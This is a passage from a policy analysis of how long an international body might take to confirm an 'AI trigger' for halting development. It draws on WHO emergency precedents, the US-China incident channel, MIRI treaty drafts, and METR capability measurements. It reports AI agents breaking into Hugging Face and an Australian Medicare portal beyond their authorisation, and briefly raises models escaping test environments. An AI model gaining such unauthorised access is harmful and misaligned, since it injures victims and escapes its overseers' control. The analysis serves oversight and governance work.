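Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of research on advanced AI that about 30 governments support. It appears roughly once a year and makes no policy recommendations, so it is even less suited to confirming a trigger during a crisis. Before a crisis, it could help governments agree on what a dangerous capability is and how to test for it.

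At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). He also encouraged countries to share lessons from serious incidents and to adopt comparable assessments and common terminology (WAM, *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards*, 2026). Such an oversight body might eventually confirm AI triggers, but so far he has only asked states to begin discussions, and he leaves office at the end of December (dpa-AFX, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*).

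### The US-China incident channel

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a communication channel for incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported the same two agreements from the Chinese side. The White House calls AI "super intelligence", or SI.

Trade officials lead the US-China AI dialogue. Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set it up within their existing economic talks and held the first session in September (Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*). The two governments scheduled the next session for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN.

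The White House fact sheet does not define an incident (Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026)). In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described a direct channel through which the United States and China would alert each other to serious incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). He said either side should be able to send prompt warnings about incidents involving its own models. A week later, it was still unclear from public statements who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

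In WHO terms, the channel covers only notification. One government would tell the other what had happened, but no committee would examine the evidence and no Director-General would make a finding. Each government would also be reporting on its own companies, so it would have the same reasons to stay silent as a state with an outbreak.

Much of what a US-China channel for AI incidents would need is still missing, according to the experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first have to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents to them. They would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and would probably need technical staff to do this.

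The experts also suggested different thresholds. Triolo thinks a likely threshold is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face breach would meet Triolo's threshold but might not meet Chan's. If the governments don't agree on a threshold beforehand, they will have to settle it during an incident, as the Emergency Committees had to settle what "extraordinary" meant.

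*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes how China's emergency system divides a crisis into prevention, warning, response and reconstruction. TC260, a Chinese cybersecurity standards committee, has adopted this framework for AI emergencies. The framework could help Chinese officials notice and report an incident, but it does not give anyone outside China a say in what they conclude.

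The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed on human involvement in any major military operation that uses AI (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA noted that no written statement from the talks includes this. Trump also said that both of them wanted at least minimal safeguards for AI. When asked what these would be, he said they had not gone into definitions (*Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*, a Romanian news report). An AI trigger cannot work without a definition, so the understanding does little to bring a trigger closer.

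The US government wants the dialogue to remain only a dialogue. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a panel discussion that the results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship allows. Even so, a channel for prompt and honest warnings could spare both governments a wait for information like the WHO's over Wuhan.

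### Draft treaties that stop development in advance

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, believes that superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from MIRI's technical governance team, proposes an agreement to halt dangerous advances in AI until development can proceed without the risk of catastrophe.

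Under this agreement, no one would have to confirm an AI trigger before the halt began. When they joined, states would accept limits on the number of floating-point operations used in training. Inspectors would enforce these limits by tracking AI chips and verifying how their owners use them. The agreement would also ban research that advances toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.

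Computing power is much easier to measure than danger. If a company runs 10,000 chips for 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds), and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, the total is 10,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 2.6 million, or roughly 10^25 operations. An inspector with reliable records of the chips can compare this figure with the limit, and experts have little to disagree about. A committee deciding whether the resulting model was dangerous would need to judge test results that the model's developers might dispute.

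However, computing power is only an indirect measure of what a model can do. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that new capabilities or methods of development could make the agreement less effective. If developers learned to build a dangerous model with less computing power, someone would have to recognize this and lower the agreement's limit, a judgement much like confirming a trigger. The parties would also have to decide which research was too dangerous and when the halt could safely end.

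The main argument against stopping in advance is that governments would give up the benefits of more advanced systems before anyone had shown that those systems were dangerous. An AI trigger lets development continue until there is a warning sign, so governments give up less and would probably find it easier to accept. But they have to trust that the sign will come early enough and that an international body will confirm it in time. Someone who expects the first clear sign to be a catastrophe has good reason to prefer the MIRI agreement.

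Political support is the more immediate obstacle. Scher and colleagues repeated in the version published in July 2026 that the will to adopt such an agreement does not yet exist. In *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier draft from the same team, MIRI separates proposals that are easier to pass and might serve as stepping stones from harder ones that would address the core of the problem. It places its own draft in the second group. An agreement with an AI trigger could be a stepping stone, because governments may find it easier to promise to stop later than to stop now.

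A second draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, would also limit computing power. According to its preamble, people should create human-level AI only once "the international community is confident" that it can be controlled and that the necessary governance is in place. Disagreement among experts would therefore be a reason to keep the limit, whereas a divided WHO committee usually meant no declaration. The treaty would need a clear rule for who speaks for the international community, because a government that wanted to resume development would have an incentive to claim that the community was already confident.

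Bayer (2025), in *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes*, calls for a new organisation, led by the European Union, to try to prevent catastrophes from autonomous AI and from the misuse of the most advanced systems. She considers the EU a natural leader because of its record of regulation and its credibility. An EU-led organisation could start without waiting for the United States and China to agree. But American and Chinese companies would hold most of the evidence it needed, and it could not stop them from developing AI at home without their governments' cooperation.

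### The arrangements side by side

| Arrangement | Who decides | Standing or assembled for the event | Access to evidence | Deadline for a finding | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO | The Director-General, advised by a committee | Committee assembled for each event | States must notify and answer requests; the WHO can use other sources | None | Non-binding recommendations to states |
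| EU scientific panel | Majority of the panel for an alert; the Commission for any action | Standing | Through the Commission, which can request information from providers | None in Article 90 | The Commission can require changes to a model or its withdrawal from the EU market |
| UN scientific panel | The panel, for its reports only | Standing | No power to demand it | None | None |
| International AI Safety Report | Its chair and writers, for the text only | Recurring | No power to demand it | None; roughly yearly editions | None |
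| US-China channel | Each government, for its own alerts | Standing channel, staff not announced | Whatever the other side shares | None announced | None announced |
| UN Security Council | Nine of 15 votes and no veto | Standing | Can investigate, but relies on states to cooperate | None | Can bind all UN members |
| MIRI draft agreement | The parties, when they join | In force before any event | Tracking of chips and verification of their use | None needed to start the halt | Binding limits on training and research |

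No existing arrangement combines good access to evidence with the power to stop development worldwide. The Security Council has that power but would learn little unless the United States and China cooperated. The EU panel can obtain evidence through the Commission, but only about models covered by EU law. The MIRI agreement would provide both, so it would require the most from governments.

### Proposals for an AI version of the PHEIC

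Some authors have suggested using the WHO's emergency declaration as a model for AI. *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency* argues that existing international rules already contain the parts of a response plan. It mentions the IHR, which allow the WHO to declare an emergency and coordinate action, and the treaties on nuclear accidents. Governments would therefore need only a plan made in advance, not complicated new institutions. Global Biz Outlook's *The World Is Not Ready for an AI Emergency* makes the same argument and says governments lack agreement on how and when to use their legal tools. Both articles ask who decides that an AI incident has become an international emergency.

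The proposal is attractive for incidents that have already done harm. If AI agents were disrupting hospitals in several countries, a recognised official who could declare an emergency and advise every government at once would be useful, even without binding powers. Existing tools are much less adequate for a halt. The IHR were written to coordinate governments that mostly want an outbreak to end, whereas a halt would require some governments to stop companies whose success they value. A non-binding declaration might persuade them, but governments' response in the six weeks after the January 2020 declaration was discouraging.

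Chatham House suggests negotiating crisis frameworks before they are needed. Diplomats could draft the text now and leave the hardest questions, including enforcement and limits on sovereignty, until states approve it and bring it into force. International organisations could also prepare procedures that don't require states to agree during a crisis. The Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI, and the UN's technology office could write protocols for incidents that cross borders.

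A framework should define the trigger and the rule for confirming it from the start, even if it leaves enforcement until later. Postponing enforcement would make a draft easier to write, and governments may accept terms in a crisis that they would reject today. But disagreement delayed some WHO declarations even though the regulations define an emergency and name the person who decides. A framework that left open who decides, and on what evidence, would give governments even more to argue about after the first warning.

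## How long might an international body take to confirm an AI trigger?

An international body would probably take about two months to confirm an AI trigger, though anything from two weeks to six months would be unsurprising. Most of that time would go into establishing what had happened, and much less into the experts' meetings. This estimate assumes that governments have already agreed on a trigger and chosen a body to confirm it, neither of which has happened.

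We can split confirmation time into four stages:

- *Verification* lasts from the first sign until the evidence is solid enough to put before a committee.
- *Convening* lasts from then until the committee first meets.
- *Advice* lasts from the first meeting until the committee advises that the trigger has been met.
- *Decision* lasts from that advice until the formal finding.

The WHO's past emergencies provide figures for convening time and for deliberation time, which covers advice and decision together. They are a poor guide to how long verification would take, because a laboratory can identify a virus but nobody has an equivalent test for a dangerous AI system. The AI incidents of 2026 are more useful for estimating that stage.

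### How long verification took in 2026

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In July, other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. The numbers in brackets are days since each break-in began.

| Step | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in begins | 11 July (0) | 18 June (0) |
| OpenAI detects the activity | 19 July (8) | By 12 August (55) |
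| OpenAI tells the victim | 20 July (9) | 10 September (84) |
| Outsiders confirm what happened | 26 August (46) | 15 September (89) |

The attack on Hugging Face lasted until 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that autonomous agents had attacked it, but OpenAI realised only on 20 July that the agents were its own (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Counting from 27 June is also defensible and would add two weeks. OpenAI's monitoring systems raised alerts on that date and on 5 July, and the company accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

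Outsiders then waited another 37 days for a full account. On 24 July OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no timeline, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The report appeared on 26 August, together with a 91-page analysis by two independent groups, Redwood Research and METR, a non-profit that measures the capabilities and risks of AI models. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked the two groups to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, so both early alerts fell outside their analysis.

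The Medicare case was slower at every step. OpenAI needed almost eight weeks to notice the break-in and another four to report it. It attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* adds that OpenAI's reporting rules put incidents affecting third parties on a "Slow Track". (The count of 84 days uses the American date of the break-in. In Australia it was already 19 June.)

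The Australian government caused some of the delay too. OpenAI emailed a public inbox that staff checked once a day, and staff saw the message almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and rated the incident's impact as "low". The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it on 19 September, nine days after the email, according to government messages summarised in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. A treaty body that relied on the Australian government to notify it would probably have heard even later.

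A trigger based on a capability could take even longer to verify than a break-in, because there is no victim to notice it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has such a threshold in its safety policy for AI that speeds up the development of better AI. This could leave people less and less time to check each new model. According to the summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold requires that progress be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and that the increase be plausibly due to AI.

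Anthropic reported in August that its models had not reached this point and invited METR to check (Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*). METR worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October and published its findings on 5 November (Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026)). METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold" by then (METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)).

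By 5 November, 113 days after 15 July, the independent assessment's answer was still only "plausible". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded from it that the threshold for dramatic acceleration had already been crossed. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" that threshold, and on 5 November its co-founder Sam McCandlish promised the company's own analysis "in the coming weeks" (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)).

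### Four cases

Each case below combines a verification time from the AI incidents with the later stages of one real health emergency. All figures are in days.

| Case | Verification | Convening | Advice | Decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 9 (OpenAI traces the Hugging Face attack) | None | None | 2 (Ebola 2026) | 11 |
| Middle | 46 (independent reports on Hugging Face) | 2 (COVID-19) | 8 | 0 | 56 |
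| Slow | 89 (Australian officials confirm the Medicare flaw) | 41 (mpox 2022) | 28 | 2 | 160 |
| Extreme | 89 (the same) | 77 (Kivu Ebola) | 273 | 0 | 439 |

In the fast case, the official in charge accepts the company's own account and acts before any committee meets. Tedros also acted before a committee met, two days after sequencing identified Bundibugyo virus. The middle case follows the COVID-19 committee, which met two days after Chinese experts confirmed that the virus spread between people and took another 8 days to advise a declaration.

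The slow case allows 30 days for deliberation. The 2022 mpox committee never advised a declaration before Tedros made one, so the 28 days under "Advice" are the time between its two meetings. In the extreme case, the committee defers three times, as the Kivu Ebola committee did.

Verification takes up more than four fifths of the time in the middle case and over half in the slow one. It may also affect the later stages, since a committee with poor evidence is more likely to defer its decision. Slow verification and slow deliberation would therefore tend to occur together, which makes very long delays more likely than if the stages were unrelated.

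The UN's scientific panel on AI published its brief on the Hugging Face breach about ten weeks after the breach, not far from the 56 days of the middle case. This is a rough check and only partly independent, because the verification time comes from the same breach. The panel also had no deadline and no formal finding to make.

Two months is therefore the best single guess. For the first trigger that such a body has to confirm, there is perhaps a 70% chance that a finding would take between two weeks and six months, about a 10% chance that it would come sooner, and about a 20% chance that it would take longer or never come. These are low-confidence judgements, because three AI cases and nine health emergencies are too few to calculate the percentages from.

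### Why an AI trigger could be harder to confirm than an outbreak

An AI company has more control over evidence about its models than a government has over evidence of an outbreak. Doctors, travellers and foreign laboratories can all reveal an outbreak, but an unreleased model's test scores exist only inside the company that built it.

METR's work at Anthropic is an example of substantial but limited cooperation. The company shared test results for unreleased models and let METR interview its staff, but it had the right to redact anything not already public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish replied that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster.

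That is a reasonable defence of redactions in a public report. A treaty committee could read the evidence in confidence, but its members would come from rival countries, and the company would fear leaks. If only a few trusted members saw the evidence, other governments would have to accept a halt without knowing why.

Experts also dispute what the tests mean. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. Informal polls can be just as misleading by overstating a model's effect. In October, some Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, which METR treated as very weak evidence.

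METR's *task horizon* is the closest thing to a standard laboratory test. It is the length of task that an AI model is predicted to complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, and measurements of task horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it describes.

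The results can also be very imprecise. METR estimated a task horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The top of that interval is 13 times the bottom, an increase that would take about 15 months if task horizons double every 120 days. A committee asked whether such a model had passed a limit of 20 hours could not have answered confidently.

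Finally, some governments could gain from a delay in confirming an AI trigger, whereas most countries want an outbreak to end wherever it started. A government may want its companies to have time to catch up or extend their lead before a halt fixes everyone's position. It could ask for another round of tests, and the request would look like ordinary scientific caution.

### Why it could be easier

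Few companies develop the most advanced AI, so inspectors would know where to look. An AI body could place permanent staff at those companies and their data centres, whereas health workers in the Kivu outbreak had to find patients in a conflict zone.

AI systems can also leave detailed digital records, whereas doctors can rarely reconstruct the start of an outbreak in such detail. But these records speed up verification only once someone examines them. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in almost two months after it happened, during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

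Governments could also set a numerical threshold in advance, which the regulations for health emergencies lack. Experts would then not have to argue over a word like "extraordinary". A threshold would work well when the measured value was far from it, but much less well when the value was close.

Anthropic's threshold, for example, applies when the company is improving its models twice as fast as before. METR's best guess was that the speedup was about twofold, but it thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. A narrower measure, based on Anthropic's own index of test results, gave 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Both ranges include values above and below the threshold.

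METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, so the figure would fall a little below two if only AI's contribution counted. It also warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent increase look larger.

A threshold therefore needs a rule for uncertain measurements. METR's estimate would have been enough if the body had to confirm the trigger whenever the plausible range included two, but it would have fallen well short if the whole range had to lie above two. A rule based on the best guess would have left the experts arguing over whether "about two" meant slightly more or slightly less than two.

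An international body would probably take longer than the WHO to confirm a capability trigger, because the company holds nearly all the evidence. It could confirm an incident faster if the victim is outside the company, especially if the harm is obvious. A catastrophic incident might need almost no verification, but a halt would then come too late to prevent it.

### What the delay would cost

If something doubles at a constant rate, it grows during a delay by a factor of

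growth = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time).

METR's original task-horizon chart showed the length of tasks AI models can handle doubling about every four months, or 120 days, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, the best models could handle tasks about 19% longer after a 30-day delay (2^(30/120) ≈ 1.19). The table compares this rate with an assumed doubling time of 12 days.

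| Delay | Growth with a 120-day doubling | Growth with an assumed 12-day doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 8 days (COVID-19 deliberation) | 1.05 times | 1.6 times |
| 30 days (mpox 2022 deliberation) | 1.19 times | 5.7 times |
| 56 days (whole middle case) | 1.4 times | 25 times |
| 160 days (whole slow case) | 2.5 times | Over 10,000 times |
| 273 days (Kivu deliberation) | 4.8 times | About 7 million times |

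At the measured rate, a deferral like the one over COVID-19 would hardly matter and a month's delay would do fairly little harm, but a nine-month delay would do serious harm. The harm would be smaller if the trend were slower. METR (2026) calculated doubling times of 131 days for models since 2023 and 197 days for its full series. With a doubling time of 197 days, growth over nine months (273 days) would be 2.6-fold instead of 4.8-fold.

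The calculation measures growth in one capability, not growth in danger. METR's original tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear goals that a computer can check. METR's November 2026 update added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one of these, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also found that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

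In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that task horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. He cites data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, where the work is messier and models complete much shorter tasks. He writes that the length of real tasks OpenAI's models completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. If he is right, the growth factors for 120 days are too high for everyday research work.

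They could still understate the danger, because danger may increase in steps. A model that almost escapes its test environment does no harm outside it, but a model 5% better might succeed. The formula also leaves out what a company does during the delay. The company might release the model to millions of users, or use it to build the next one, without any change in the model's own task horizon.

The 12-day doubling time is hypothetical. Mpox cases doubled about that quickly between the two committee meetings of 2022, but no measure of AI capability discussed here has. Progress would have to become ten times as fast as METR's trend, whereas METR estimates a twofold increase at Anthropic over the past year. The last two figures in that column show that such growth could not continue for long.

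A faster rate is still worth considering, because the acceleration may build on itself. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that an AI system good enough to replace all of a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. The forecast is contested and doesn't support 12 days in particular. But if progress did become that fast, taking two months to confirm a trigger would be far too long, and even the COVID-19 committee's 8 days would be a significant delay.

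### Can a dozen health events predict anything about AI?

Health emergencies and AI triggers differ so much that one could reject the comparison. The WHO has decades of experience with outbreaks, while no international body has ever confirmed an AI trigger. The record of WHO emergency declarations is also too small and uneven to forecast how many days an AI committee would deliberate.

The WHO record is more useful as evidence of what can go wrong. Three of the eight committees that met before a declaration deferred the decision. An AI committee would face a similar decision, so it would be imprudent to plan on an immediate answer.

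If health events are a poor guide to AI, they give no reason to expect either a slow or a fast finding. Excluding them would widen the range of plausible delays but would not clearly shift its centre, because most of the middle estimate comes from an AI incident.

That AI evidence also has weaknesses. Both break-ins involved the same company, which has since admitted that its protocols were inadequate, so it may report any future incident sooner. But we know about these incidents only because someone detected and disclosed them. An incident that a company never noticed or never reported would take much longer to verify.

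### Ways to shorten the wait

Better access to evidence would save more time than a faster committee. In the middle case, letting the decider act before the committee deliberates would cut the total from 56 days to 48. If independent evaluators already worked inside the company and could confirm the evidence on the day the company traced the incident, the total would fall to 19 days, even with the full 8 days of deliberation.

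Anthropic has committed to embedded evaluators of this kind. They would help an international body only if they could report to it directly, without the company's permission. Companies would have to accept more exposure of their secrets, but inspections do not stop any work, so a false alarm at this stage would do little harm.

A reporting deadline would also help. States must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event. If OpenAI had been required to notify Australia within 24 hours of logging the Medicare break-in, the government would have known by 13 August, four weeks earlier than it did. The notice should go to an office that is always staffed. A deadline would not have shortened the eight weeks OpenAI took to notice the break-in.

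The agreement could also require the committee to meet within 48 hours and answer within a week. The members might answer no when time ran out, so the agreement would have to specify what happens if they are divided. If a tie counted as confirmation, the COVID-19 committee's even split would have produced a declaration on the first day it met, but the mpox committee's nine-to-six vote against would still have meant no.

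A more ambitious design is a provisional halt that would begin when the committee was called and last until it decided. The halt would have to continue even if the committee first said no. All three WHO committees that deferred gave their first answer within two days, so a halt that ended with that answer would have made almost no difference. A fixed minimum, such as 30 days, would avoid this problem.

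The WHO's record gives an idea of how much unnecessary restriction provisional measures might cause. If a 30-day measure had started at the first meeting for each of the 11 events that went to a committee before any declaration, it would have brought protection forward by a total of 77 days across the eight that became emergencies. That includes 30 of the 273 days between the first meeting and the declaration for the Kivu Ebola outbreak. It would also have imposed 90 days of unnecessary restrictions across the three events that did not become emergencies. This would be worthwhile if a day of unchecked danger did more than about 1.2 times as much harm as a day of unnecessary restrictions.

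The balance depends on how often the alarm is real. Let *p* be the probability that the trigger has been met, *h* the harm from one more day without a halt if it has, and *c* the cost of one day of halting for nothing if it has not. A provisional halt is then worth its cost when

*p* × *h* > (1 − *p*) × *c*.

If *p* is 50%, the harm only has to exceed the cost, but if *p* is 10%, the harm has to be more than nine times the cost. People who expect a dangerous AI system to cause a catastrophe will accept a smaller *p* than people who expect a repairable cyberattack. Neither *h* nor *c* is known, so governments would have to settle this disagreement when they wrote the agreement.

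A provisional halt should therefore start only after some verification. On 16 September OpenAI published six reports of misaligned behaviour by its models. If these had led to six consecutive 30-day worldwide halts, development would have stopped for half a year. Companies would also have a strong reason to keep quiet about an incident if reporting it stopped their work. Even without that threat, OpenAI took four weeks to report the Medicare break-in.

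Limiting the provisional halt to the model involved would reduce both problems. The company would stop using that model and training its successors, while its competitors continued. A false alarm would do much less harm, and the company could act at once. By comparison, most governments outside Asia took about six weeks to impose broad measures after the COVID-19 declaration. But a competitor might be about to build an equally dangerous system, and the halt would still punish the company that reported the problem.

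Governments could instead accept the delay and set the trigger low enough to allow for it. In the slow case, a capability that doubles every 120 days grows to 2.5 times its initial level before the body confirms the trigger, so the trigger would have to be at 40% of the dangerous level. In the middle case, 72% would be enough. A low trigger would stop development too soon if confirmation were quick. If the body confirmed the 40% trigger in 11 days, developers would have to stop about five months before their systems became dangerous. With a doubling time of 12 days, even the middle case would require a trigger at 4% of the dangerous level, which many harmless systems might already exceed.
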